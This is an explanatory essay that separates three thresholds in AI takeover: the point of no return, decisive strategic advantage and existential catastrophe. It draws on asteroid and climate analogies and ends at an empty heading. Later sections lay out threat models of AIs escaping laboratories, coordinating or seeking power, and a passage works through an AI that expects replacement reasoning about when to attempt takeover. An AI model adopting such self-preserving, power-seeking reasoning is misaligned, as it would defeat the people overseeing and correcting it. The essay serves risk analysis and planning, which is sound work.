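# Point of no return, decisive strategic advantage and existential catastrophe: telling apart three thresholds in AI takeover

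## Three moments in an AI catastrophe

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world's future against humanity's wishes, by force or other means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines far more intelligent than people, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

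The usual argument for taking this possibility seriously is that an AI could be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do more and more of the research, people should expect systems that can outsmart them. Many of these systems would pursue goals, and if those goals conflict with what people want, the systems may choose to disempower whoever is trying to control them. The paper adds that researchers have no widely agreed way of aligning or controlling advanced AI. A reader who doubts any of these steps can still need the vocabulary, because believers and sceptics both argue about dates.

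The phrase "loss of control" appears in the same discussions but is much broader. It means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, whether the loss is local and reversible or global and permanent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that erased and rewrote the whole codebase of an Amazon Web Services environment, which was a problem for a company but did not threaten humanity. The paper also counts systems that run exactly as built but whose goals nobody can change any more. Such systems lack corrigibility, the property of letting people correct them.

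Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability or have some effect. Many of them date a capability milestone, a moment defined only by what AI can do, such as automating all coding. Others give a year for "takeover", "doom" or when it will be "too late". Writers use these terms interchangeably, but they can refer to three different moments: when people lose the ability to prevent the outcome, when an AI could win if it tried, and when the damage is done and permanent.

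### The last launch and the impact

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth. The last day to launch a deflection mission with a reasonable chance of success comes before the day the asteroid hits. Between those two days, nobody has died and the sky looks the same, but a mission can no longer help.

Space agencies rehearse this problem with invented asteroids, and their exercises illustrate how the earlier date works. *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (Barbee, Benson and colleagues, 2021) considers an asteroid discovered on 19 April 2021 that may strike on 20 October. The change in velocity needed to make it miss grows from 25.5 centimetres per second six months before impact to 65.9 three months before, which is about the earliest an interceptor could arrive. For an asteroid some 130 metres across, a push of that size would take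 roughly 294,000 kilograms of impactors, or about 37 launches of a heavy NASA rocket, beginning two weeks after discovery.

Deflection was therefore impractical from the day the object was discovered. Space agencies also could not have launched any other kind of spacecraft in time with the infrastructure they had. The deadline for acting in space with existing means had passed before the discovery.

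But Barbee and colleagues also considered a case in which rockets could launch within about two to six weeks of an order. A spacecraft leaving in mid-June could then reach the asteroid on 20 September and try to break it up with a nuclear device. If the device worked as modelled, the probability of impact would fall from 5% to about 1.8%. The asteroid and the impact date are the same in both versions, but the deadline for acting changes with the means available.

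A later exercise by NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS), by contrast, begins with an imaginary asteroid that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of striking on 24 April 2041, nearly 17 years after its discovery. A spacecraft then flies past and refines the orbit. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification*, dated 28 April 2028, puts the probability of impact at 100%. Thirteen years remain, and planners in the exercise go on to compare impactors, ion beams and nuclear devices. The 100% is the probability of impact if nobody intervenes, so it doesn't mean that it is too late to prevent one.

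The response window is the time between the first usable warning and the point of no return. Astronomers tried to lengthen this window for the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a survey telescope in Chile found on 27 December 2024. Attention later turned to a possible collision with the Moon in December 2032. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), astronomers could not practically observe the asteroid again until 2028, too late to prepare a redirect mission if they then confirmed an impact. They therefore searched old survey images, hoping to get an answer sooner.

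The asteroid comparison illustrates the order of events but not the stakes, because the asteroids in the exercises threaten regions rather than humanity's survival. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said he had been surprised to learn that none of the known deflection methods works on asteroids large enough to threaten human extinction. An asteroid ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one a kilometre across, and is that much harder to push.

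### What changes when there is an opponent

An asteroid does not hide, wait for a better moment, or change course because people are watching it or preparing a rocket, so two dates are enough to describe the problem.

A misaligned AI that pursues goals might cooperate only until it could resist successfully. A third date therefore matters: the day the AI, or a group of AIs acting together, becomes able to win, even if nothing visible happens then.

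*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky's version of the claim about ability, which describes an AI strong enough to beat all of humanity together if for some reason that became its goal. By this he means that the AI could literally kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and subtle manipulation does not count. Whether an AI would come to have that goal is a separate question, so someone can accept Karnofsky's claim and still think a takeover very unlikely.

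### The three thresholds and where their names come from

The point of no return is the last moment at which a specified group, using specified means, could still begin an effort with a specified chance of averting the outcome. The term entered discussions of AI timelines in October 2020 through a LessWrong post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Kokotajlo defined it as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argued that forecasts should target this day, which may come years before any AI rules anything. He allowed that people might lose their influence gradually over several years instead of on one date.

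Kokotajlo credited the idea to Ord and quoted him from the podcast. Ord had been explaining his estimate of a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact. Some harms, such as those of climate change, arrive long after their causes, and for these he wanted to "focus on the time of action". He then gave the asteroid himself as a clear example. The critical moment might be the last chance to launch a deflection programme, or the last chance to start stockpiling enough food. Those dates would differ because deflection prevents the impact, while stockpiling lets people live through it.

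Some of the options for preventing an AI catastrophe are very ordinary. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is gaining power in unintended ways and stopping it. An easy case would be a laboratory that sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. The paper's harder question is whether correction would be enough to avert catastrophe once misaligned systems are in use. The point of no return is still ahead as long as enough correction remains possible.

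A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an agent, or a set of agents, would succeed in taking control of the world if it tried. The phrase comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, which defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an AI has such an advantage depends on what it can do relative to everyone else's ability to resist. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. A later version of the entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. An AI able to wreck civilization might be unable to rule what was left, which matters when judging whether an AI could win.

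An agent can hold a decisive strategic advantage and never use it. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader offered the example of the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb. If it had attacked Soviet cities and quickly built more weapons, it might have gone on to dominate the world, but it did not try. Another reader doubted that it could have succeeded, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The two could not settle the question even with the whole historical record available, because the war never happened. Claims that a future AI holds a decisive strategic advantage are hard to settle for the same reason, and there is less evidence to judge them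 by.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The term can refer to the event or to the state of the world it leaves behind. It derives from Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible, but Bostrom classed both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He also argued that people have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error, which doesn't work for existential risks because nobody would be able to learn from the error.

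Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, restated existential risk as a threat either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. Extinction is only one of his four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but loses its chances of a desirable future. A related term, permanent disempowerment, means that humans live on but can never regain control over their collective future. Writers disagree about whether every such future is a catastrophe.

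A takeover and an existential catastrophe are also separate events, as a small piece of algebra in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes plain. The paper uses "takeover" more loosely than the definition at the start, so that it includes control passing to a well-aligned AI. It then finds two routes from takeover to doom. Either the AI is misaligned from the outset, or it begins aligned but cannot be corrected, and its aims drift away from human preferences at some later time. Write T for the probability of takeover, m for the chance that the AI is misaligned from the start, and c for the chance that an initially aligned AI is beyond correction. The probability of doom is then

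T × [m + (1 − m) × c].

With invented values of 20% for T and one half each for m and c, the same set of beliefs gives a 20% chance of takeover and a 15% chance of doom. On the second route, doom may come long after the takeover.

Ord's usage doesn't fit this scheme, because he defines the existential catastrophe as the moment humanity loses its potential. In the asteroid case, that is the day of the last possible launch rather than the day people die. His definition is coherent and suits his purpose of adding up risks over a century. But separate names for the deadline and the damage are more useful to someone who wants to know how much time is left to act.

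### What "by 2030" could mean

A forecast that AI will "take over by 2030" may refer to the point of no return. It would then mean that nothing the relevant group could start after 2030 would have a good enough chance of working, though daily life may look much as it does now and people may still hold every government office. A research programme that starts in late 2026 and needs five years to produce anything would come too late. Kokotajlo had decisions about whether to start such work in mind, because AI timelines kept coming up in conversations about career plans.

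A forecast of a decisive strategic advantage by 2030 means that some AI could win a struggle for control by then. The AI might not start one, since the forecast doesn't cover its goals. If the forecast is instead of an existential catastrophe by 2030, people will be extinct or will have permanently lost most of their future by the end of that year. Work to prevent this has to succeed earlier, perhaps much earlier.

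The three claims also require different evidence. Survivors in January 2031 could tell immediately that humanity was not extinct. To judge whether an AI could have won, they would have to reason about a contest that had not taken place, as the readers arguing over the atomic bomb did. To judge whether the point of no return had passed, they would have to assess plans that nobody had yet tried.

So two people who both predict an AI takeover in 2030 may expect very different futures, because they may be dating different moments. Someone who says 2028, meaning the point of no return, may expect the same future as someone who says 2035, meaning the catastrophe.

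## How to set the point of no return

Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* illustrates the point of no return with three situations in which it is already too late, even though no AI holds political power, gives people orders or has a monopoly on violence.

In the first scenario, a laboratory has built a superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at all intellectual work, and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon finish and deploy their own misaligned systems, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The laboratory could oppose these systems only by releasing its own. Kokotajlo considers it too late to prevent a takeover at that point, even if the takeover itself takes years.

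In his second situation, weak, narrow AIs have spread through the economy and are starting to accelerate it, which is the beginning of a slow takeoff. No system is superhuman, but capabilities are improving much faster than the methods for making AI safe. The systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks proposals to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. People who worry about the risk wish they had done more research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

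In the third situation, AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Factions with more money and data have better persuasion tools, and every question has become so tribal that nobody can get AI companies or governments to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people trying to reduce the risk falls apart, or its members get worse at finding the truth and making good plans. This situation depends on the disputed assumption that AI would make persuasion far more effective than focus groups and audience testing already do.

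In the second and third situations, the point of no return comes before the milestones that forecasters often try to date, such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or a doubling of world output in four years. Kokotajlo distrusted economic milestones in particular. He later collected his posts in *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, where he called this post and his argument against using GDP as a metric the two most important.

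Kokotajlo allows that influence might fade gradually, in which case the fading could have begun years before he wrote. He mentions this near the end of the post but does not say how anyone would then choose a date for the point of no return.

### A falling ball and two nets

In a later review of LessWrong's 2020 posts, one reader raised this weakness in a comment on *The date of AI Takeover*. The reader agreed that people have to intervene before an outcome happens to prevent it, but objected that Kokotajlo had described the point of no return as a feature of the world. In the reader's view, it is a feature of somebody's planning and exists only relative to a class of interventions.

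The reviewer's example was a ball with a mass of one kilogram in free fall. When does it become too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground? Nobody can say without knowing what is available to catch it. Suppose it is a net, and the net breaks if the ball arrives with too much momentum, which is mass multiplied by speed. (The comment gives the net's limit as a force, but the calculation needs a momentum.) The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed in every second of its fall. If the net can absorb a momentum of P kilogram metres per second, it will work until

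t = P / (1 kg × 9.8 m/s²).

A net that can absorb 20 kg m/s can catch a 1 kg ball during the first 20/9.8, or about 2.0, seconds of its fall. One that can absorb 40 kg m/s can catch it during the first 4.1 seconds or so. The stronger net doubles the time for acting, but a ball dropped from 100 metres still lands after about 4.5 seconds if nothing catches it. A ball dropped from 15 metres never gets fast enough to break even the weaker net, so there is no point of no return until it touches the ground.

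The point of no return depends on how strong the net is, so nobody can find the date first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy. People make the same mistake about AI when they take "we have until 2030" as given and then ask what to do with the time.

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with nearly all of this and had not made the error himself. His definition refers to a "we", which could be a group or a single person, whose present influence could shrink drastically depending on events. Another reader defended him similarly, pointing out that the opening sentence defines the point of no return by what people are able to do.

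The reviewer still objected that influence in the real world depends on so many interacting causes that there is probably no identifiable point of no return, even for a particular group. If influence did collapse at one moment, that would be a surprising empirical fact that needed explaining. A historian could say exactly when an AI seized power, but the date when it became too late would depend on which alternative histories the historian considered. Someone pessimistic about alignment should also conclude that most of the chances are already gone. Some were lost when OpenAI launched, and others in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on the problem.

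Kokotajlo answered that he had meant his definition to exclude this last conclusion. He measures the loss against the influence people have now. They may have had much more influence five years ago, but the point of no return comes when they have lost most of what remains.

The date of a point of no return depends on what options a given actor has. Once those options are specified, the date can be exact, so planners can still use the concept if they state the assumptions behind the date.

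### Four entries

Anyone who gives a date for the point of no return should specify who is acting, what they can do, what they want to prevent, and what chance of success is good enough.

The date of the point of no return can depend heavily on which group it is set for. In Kokotajlo's first situation, the cautious laboratory has run out of options, but its rivals could still avert the disaster by not deploying their systems, and so could a government with the power to stop them. The point of no return has passed for the laboratory but not for the others. Taking all of humanity as the group gives the latest date, because it includes everyone who could do anything. But humanity rarely acts together, so that date is of little use to a graduate student choosing a thesis topic.

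The means must be ones the group could realistically find and carry out. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if "could" covers anything physically possible, there is practically no point of no return, since somebody could always type the source code of a friendly AI. Nobody knows what that code is, so typing it doesn't belong on the list of means.

A point of no return is harder to set when it depends on political will. *AI timelines and points of no return* describes a "soft" point of no return, when people could in theory still turn off very powerful AI systems but there is too little geopolitical will to do it. A commenter questioned whether this is a point of no return, since will fluctuates and governments that lack it now may find it later.

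Whether a government's reluctance to act counts as an obstacle depends on whose point of no return is being set. The government can't count its own reluctance, because it could decide otherwise, but campaigners trying to persuade it can. The point of no return is also the *last* moment for effective action. If governments are unwilling to order a shutdown in 2031 but change their minds in 2033, while a shutdown would still work, then the point of no return was not in 2031. Someone who places it in 2031 has to argue that governments are unlikely to become willing in time, which is a political forecast.

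The outcome must also be specified carefully, because preventing a takeover, preventing extinction and recovering control after a takeover may have different deadlines. Kokotajlo later added a note to his post distinguishing points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes. Forecasts of AI progress apply only to the first kind, but someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider the chance that a nuclear war or a pandemic makes the plan pointless before AI does.

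Finally, people who agree on the facts can still set the date years apart if they require different chances of success. Suppose a group's best plan has a 60% chance of working if it starts in 2026, and each year of delay lowers that chance by five percentage points. Someone who requires a 50% chance would put the point of no return in 2028, and someone who requires only 20% would put it in 2034.

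With all four entries filled in, a claim might read: "After 2029, the United States and China could no longer start a programme of data-centre inspections with at least an even chance of preventing a takeover by misaligned AI before 2050." The date is invented, but the claim is more definite than "It will be too late by 2029", and so easier to dispute. A critic might argue that inspections would work faster than the claim assumes, or that the two governments have other means available.

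The right date for the point of no return depends on the decision someone has to make. A foundation choosing between a ten-year research programme and a two-year lobbying campaign should work out a separate date for each.

### Absolute and relative versions

Kokotajlo ends his argument by describing the point of no return both as the date when it is "too late for us to change the direction things are going" and as the date when we have "significantly less influence" than we used to. He treats these as the same date, but they can be different.

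Let A(t) be the probability of averting the bad outcome if the group starts its best available plan at time t, and N(t) the probability if the group does nothing. An absolute definition sets the point of no return at the last time when A(t) is at least some set level, such as one half. A relative definition measures the group's influence as A(t) − N(t) and sets the point of no return at the time when the group has lost most of its present influence.

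If someone thinks that even the best plan has only a 5% chance of working, then on the absolute version with a level of one half, the point of no return has already passed. But five percentage points of survival matter a great deal, and the relative version gives the date by which this person would lose most of them. The relative version also suits people with little influence. A single researcher might change the odds by a hundredth of a percentage point, so whether A(t) is above one half hardly depends on what the researcher does.

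A relative definition must also require that the probability of catastrophe is still high when the group loses its influence. Suppose that the probability of averting a catastrophe today is 40% if the group does nothing and 60% if it follows its best plan, so its influence is worth 20 percentage points. If the figures fall to 5% and 7% some years later, the group has lost nine-tenths of its influence, which is what Kokotajlo had in mind. But if other people solve the alignment problem and the figures rise to 97% and 99%, the group's influence also shrinks to two points, in this case because the danger has nearly gone.

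It also needs a fixed starting date. Kokotajlo measures loss against "the amount of influence we currently have", which depends on when the calculation is made. If a group's influence halves every two years, nine-tenths of it will be gone in about six years and eight months. Someone who calculates this in October 2026 will expect the point of no return in mid-2033, but someone who recalculates in October 2030, starting from the influence that remains then, will expect it in 2037. The date can keep receding until the group has almost no influence left. Using a fixed baseline, such as the group's influence in October 2026, prevents this.

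A steady decline of this kind has no natural cut-off. This is the main difficulty for writers on gradual disempowerment, who expect people to lose influence bit by bit without any AI seizing power. A forecaster can still give one date for when half of that influence will be gone and another for when nine-tenths will be, which describes the decline better than a single date would.

### A deadline that scientists can calculate

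Climate scientists have defined a point of no return with the same parts and quantified it. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) starts from a safe region, such as all climates below a certain temperature, a set of possible emission cuts, and the lowest probability of staying safe that society would tolerate. The point of no return is the first year in which even the most extreme cut in the set is not enough to meet that probability. The group is implicitly whoever sets the world's emissions.

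The climate study uses two definitions of failure. In the first, the climate stays outside the safe region for more than a set number of years. In the second, it is outside the region in 2100, however long it has been there. A world that overheats for decades and recovers by the end of the century could fail the first test and pass the second. The study dates the point of no return by when greenhouse gas concentrations start to respond to the cuts, so the decision to act has to come earlier.

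Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) then asked in *The point of no return for climate action* how late the world could start cutting emissions and still meet the temperature targets of the Paris Agreement. They built a simplified model that reproduces the average warming and the spread of results across a large collection of detailed climate models. In the simplified model, emissions grow by 1% a year until a chosen starting year. From then on, the share of renewable energy, which was 14% in 2015, rises by a fixed number of percentage points each year until it reaches 100%.

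Because the model includes random variation, running it many times with the same starting year produces a range of temperatures for 2100. The fraction of runs that end below the target is the probability of success. The researchers delayed the starting year until this fraction fell below the level they required.

They compared three speeds of transition. At two percentage points a year, which they call moderate although it is much faster than the change they observed between 2005 and 2015, the transition takes 43 years. At five points a year it takes about 17. In the third case all emissions stop at once, which nobody expects but which marks the physical limit. For a target of 2°C, without any technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air, Aengenheyster and colleagues found these points of no return:

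| Speed of transition | 50% chance of success | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Five points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| All emissions stop at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

Moving from two points a year to five delays the point of no return by ten years in every column. Requiring a 95% chance of success instead of 67% brings it forward by 13 years in every row. The date also depends on the temperature target. With the moderate transition and a 67% chance, it was 2018 for 1.5°C, the year the paper came out, and 2035 for 2°C. Large-scale removal of carbon dioxide later in the century would delay these dates to 2026 and 2042. Across all these choices, the point of no return for 2°C ranges from 2022 to 2062.

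Uncertainty about the climate itself has a smaller effect. The most influential parameter in the model scales the warming effect of greenhouse gases. Changing it by 10% moves the 2051 date in the table six years earlier or eight years later. Aengenheyster and colleagues warn that their crude treatment of gases other than carbon dioxide may make their dates slightly too late. The calculation is also eight years old and assumes emissions start from 2015 levels, so the dates are better evidence of how the method behaves than of how much time is left.

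Missing one of these deadlines does not make failure certain. If the moderate transition started in 2040, five years after the 67% deadline, the world would still have a 47% chance of staying below 2°C. That is 20 percentage points lower than if it had started on time, but far better than if it never started. Likewise, a claim that the point of no return for AI has passed does not imply that failure is certain or that late action is useless, unless whoever makes it has set the required chance of success close to zero.

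The table also suggests a way to deal with the problem of the net. Governments need more than one row to decide how fast to change their energy supply. By comparing rows, they can see how much more time a faster transition would give them and weigh that against its cost. People planning for AI could likewise estimate separate dates for the point of no return under voluntary safety research, binding regulation and an international halt.

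Climate scientists can run their models thousands of times and count successes. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development, so people have to use judgement to estimate the chance that an alignment programme begun in 2029 would succeed. Two careful people may therefore place the point of no return decades apart. They can still specify exactly which group, means and outcome they have in mind, so that they are estimating the same thing.

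Even a calculated date can be reported without the conditions it depends on. The European Geosciences Union's press release *Deadline for climate action* (2018) carried a headline urging strong action before 2035 to keep warming below 2°C. That date comes from the moderate row and the 67% column. The headline mentions neither, so someone who read only the headline would not know that a faster transition could start ten years later, or that meeting the 2035 deadline still leaves a one-in-three chance of missing the target.

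## How to judge whether an AI could win

While a point of no return depends on what people can still do, a decisive strategic advantage depends on how a struggle for control would end if an AI started one. When Bostrom introduced the term in 2014, he was mainly thinking of research projects racing one another, and he asked whether one could get far enough ahead to dominate the world.

Bostrom treated it as a separate question whether the winner would use this position to suppress its rivals. Human organisations often hold back because their members worry that allies will overthrow them next and dislike staking everything on a gamble, and because conquest is expensive and kills people. Bostrom expected these considerations to restrain a unified artificial agent less, but that is a claim about the agent's motives, which his definition does not specify.

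A decisive strategic advantage is relative to everyone else's strength, so no test of an AI on its own can show that it has one. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, gives the example of biological warfare, where how skilled an AI must be to be dangerous depends on how good the world's defences are. Better defences can delay an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, or take away one it already has.

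*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes "strategically superhuman" AI as a threshold, meaning an AI agent that is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, such as predicting what people will do, forming coalitions and carrying out plans over years. A reader pointed out that if people use AI to improve their strategy, the best human groups will keep getting better, and perhaps no AI will ever overtake them. The author agreed that this was possible in principle but did not rely on it, because AIs could copy most of what made the humans stronger.

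### One AI or several

Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* extends the idea from one AI to several. Carlsmith, a philosopher, distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

| Kind | What would be true | What it needs to end in disaster | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | That agent tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
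| Coordination | A set of agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, though people can delay it by relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs and by blocking coordination |
| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose power if a set of agents all sought power within a short period, even separately | All of them make that choice within the short period | Harder still, because blocking coordination does not prevent it |
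| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if they did so over a long period | All of them make that choice within the long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith roughly treats AI instances, such as copies of one model, as a single agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcome in the world. Copies that each care only about their own fate are separate agents, and so are AIs from two laboratories that happen to want the same thing.

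Preventing a unilateral advantage may create a coordination advantage. People may need a superintelligent AI working on cybersecurity to stop a superintelligent hacker, or another AI to supervise one whose behaviour they cannot follow. If only agents B, C and D keep agent A from taking over, the four may be able to take over together.

Carlsmith thinks the world will probably come to depend on AIs in this way if development continues unabated. But he says people might get enough protection from ordinary tools, non-agent AI systems, or areas of technology where defending is easier than attacking. The AIs might also lack a private channel for coordinating.

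AIs can have a correlation advantage without conspiring. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and starts gathering power on servers in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but they may not have time if it comes a few days after. Several AIs might also act at nearly the same moment because a war or natural disaster has made success more likely for all of them, or because they see another AI try to take over.

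Even if it is hard to prevent AIs from gaining an advantage, that advantage may be unlikely to end in disaster. For example, if humanity would lose only if every AI happened to seek power at the same moment, people could live with that weakness for a long time.

### When safety starts to depend on motives

People who worry about AI alignment often say that humanity must succeed on the "first critical try". Carlsmith ties this phrase to the first moment when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage. Before then, an AI that tried to take over would fail, but afterward people are safe only if the AIs that could win choose not to try.

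A critical try is not necessarily very dangerous. Carlsmith points out that sipping from a new bottle of water is one, because anyone who swallowed a deadly poison would have no chance to learn from the mistake. Hardly anyone worries, because the water is almost certainly safe. People have also succeeded at complicated things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising under similar conditions where failure would do less harm. But people may not know when a critical try is taking place, and surviving one does not end the danger if they go on to build a more powerful AI.

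Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that practice will be enough. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides the problem into a "before" and an "after" (Steven Adler's review quotes the passage at length). In the "before" period, the AI is too weak to kill everyone and cannot resist attempts to change its goals. Once the "after" period begins, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers will then have to rely on methods they could test only on the weaker AI.

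A LessWrong discussion, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, includes the two writers' comparison of an AI to a co-worker named Bob. Someone considering making Bob dictator of a country could first test him as mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with a real army.

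Yudkowsky and Soares put their threshold in nearly the same place as Carlsmith, but an AI could cross theirs without crossing his. Their "before" period ends once an AI can either kill everyone or resist having its goals changed, and it may become able to resist first. For example, an AI that has copied itself out of its developers' reach might be impossible to correct but still too weak to defeat humanity.

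A commenter on Carlsmith's post went further and separated critical tries from decisive advantage altogether. Suppose people make misaligned AIs integral to the world economy, cannot reverse this, and realise their mistake only years later. The critical try was the decision to deploy those AIs, even if the world's defences could defeat a military coup. So the last chance to get alignment right does not have to come when an AI becomes able to win by force.

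### Enough power to cause a catastrophe

Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for the weaker position of an AI that could do enormous harm but could not win. He defines it as enough power to pose "a catastrophic risk to human society", and he counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

An AI could reach this threshold without being superintelligent. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala argues that it would need only a few crucial capabilities, which could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to full superintelligence. He notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal.

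A failed takeover attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people. It could also lead to something worse, because governments weakened by the disaster would find it harder to coordinate and plan, and might then fail to control another AI. A forecast that no AI will be able to win before 2035 doesn't mean the years until then will be safe.

### Testing a claimed advantage

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes questions for judging claims that someone could use advanced AI to dominate the world. The questions mainly concern countries, companies or groups that control an AI, but an analyst can also ask them about an AI acting for itself.

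The analyst first names a pathway, a particular way of gaining control, and asks whether it relies on technology that experts already consider plausible or on a fundamental breakthrough. Next, the analyst asks who could use the pathway and what materials it requires. Then the analyst estimates the "breakout time", how long the actor would need to control the AI, and considers what other people could do to stop the attempt.

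Suppose someone claims that an AI could win in 2032 because it will be running most of the world's factories. The pathway is control of industry, and the materials include electricity, spare parts and whatever human labour the factories still need. If technicians still repair the machines, they could refuse to work. If the AI would need two years to manage without them, it would have to keep people from noticing or reacting for that long. Meanwhile, owners could keep manual controls, and governments could forbid one system from running a whole supply chain. Anyone defending the claim would have to explain how the AI would overcome each of these obstacles.

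The AI's resources may also include people, so an analyst who counts only its machines could underestimate it. In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of decisive strategic advantage, because a few hundred men had defeated millions. Others objected that European diseases and many local rebels had helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

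Some capabilities stop working once opponents learn of them and prepare. Their holder can't threaten others with them, as a country can with a weapon everyone knows about, and can benefit only by using them. If an AI's advantage depended on secrecy, people could remove it by discovering it. Pimpale also asks whether the victim could retaliate. An attacker that can destroy its enemy but not prevent a devastating response can still be deterred, unless it doesn't care about what it would lose.

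Unlike Bostrom, Pimpale makes willingness part of the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. An actor needs both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own. A weapon too horrible for a democracy to use gives that democracy no decisive advantage, though it might give one to a terrorist group. This definition makes sense for governments whose limits are well known, but for an AI it is better to keep ability and willingness separate, because people are unsure of its motives.

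No list of pathways will be complete. Pimpale expects the first dangerous technologies to be ones people can already foresee, much as H. G. Wells foresaw atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, but includes a category for "unknown unknowns". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the result of a contest can be predictable even when the moves are not. A beginner who plays a top chess program will lose, though nobody can say how. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks an AI is harmless because every known pathway has a countermeasure. It is much less useful for estimating when an AI could win, because it doesn't establish how large the gap in ability has to be.

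### What chance of winning is enough?

Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the ability to take over is a matter of degree. Any attempt has some probability of success, so there may be no specific moment when an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, just a succession of AIs, each more likely to win than the last. A commenter on his post asked whether a try becomes critical when the chance of winning passes 50%, 90% or 99%.

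The choice can move the date by years. Suppose the best-placed AI has a 10% chance of success at the start of 2029 and its odds double every six months. Going from a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to a 95% chance (odds of 19 to 1) multiplies the odds by 171, which takes about 7.4 doublings. The chance of success would pass 50% around August 2030 and 95% in September 2032. If the odds doubled every month instead, it would reach 95% by August 2029.

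An AI might act long before it is confident of winning. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance of winning is highest, even if that chance is slim.

An AI that expects its developers to replace it faces a similar choice. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 95% chance in three years, but has only a 5% chance of still being in operation by then. If it waits, its chance of winning is 0.05 × 0.95, or a little under 5%, so trying now gives it a better chance. It may still not try if it values what it would lose by failing. Bostrom observes that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, but he thinks an AI could have preferences that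 make such gambles attractive.

The AI would have to rely on its own estimate of its chance of success, which might be wrong. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined an AI whose chance of success rises by one percentage point a day and which will try to take over once it believes the chance is 23%. If its developers can trick it into overestimating the chance by five points, it will act on day 18, when the real chance is 18%. They will probably stop it and can then study what went wrong. The participant did not know how they would then make the AI safe on day 23.

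Another participant accepted that an AI with a 10% chance of winning might make an early attempt and so give people a warning. But they argued that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a new situation, because it would have a strong incentive to rebel that earlier AIs mostly lacked. A third participant doubted that there would be many early attempts, because AIs clever enough to have a reasonable chance would know to wait, and developers might go straight from a model that could not win to one that almost certainly could.

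A forecast of decisive strategic advantage therefore needs to state what probability of a successful takeover counts as decisive. That probability should be lower for forecasting when AIs might start trying to take over than for forecasting when resistance would be nearly hopeless.

### Will any AI get that far?

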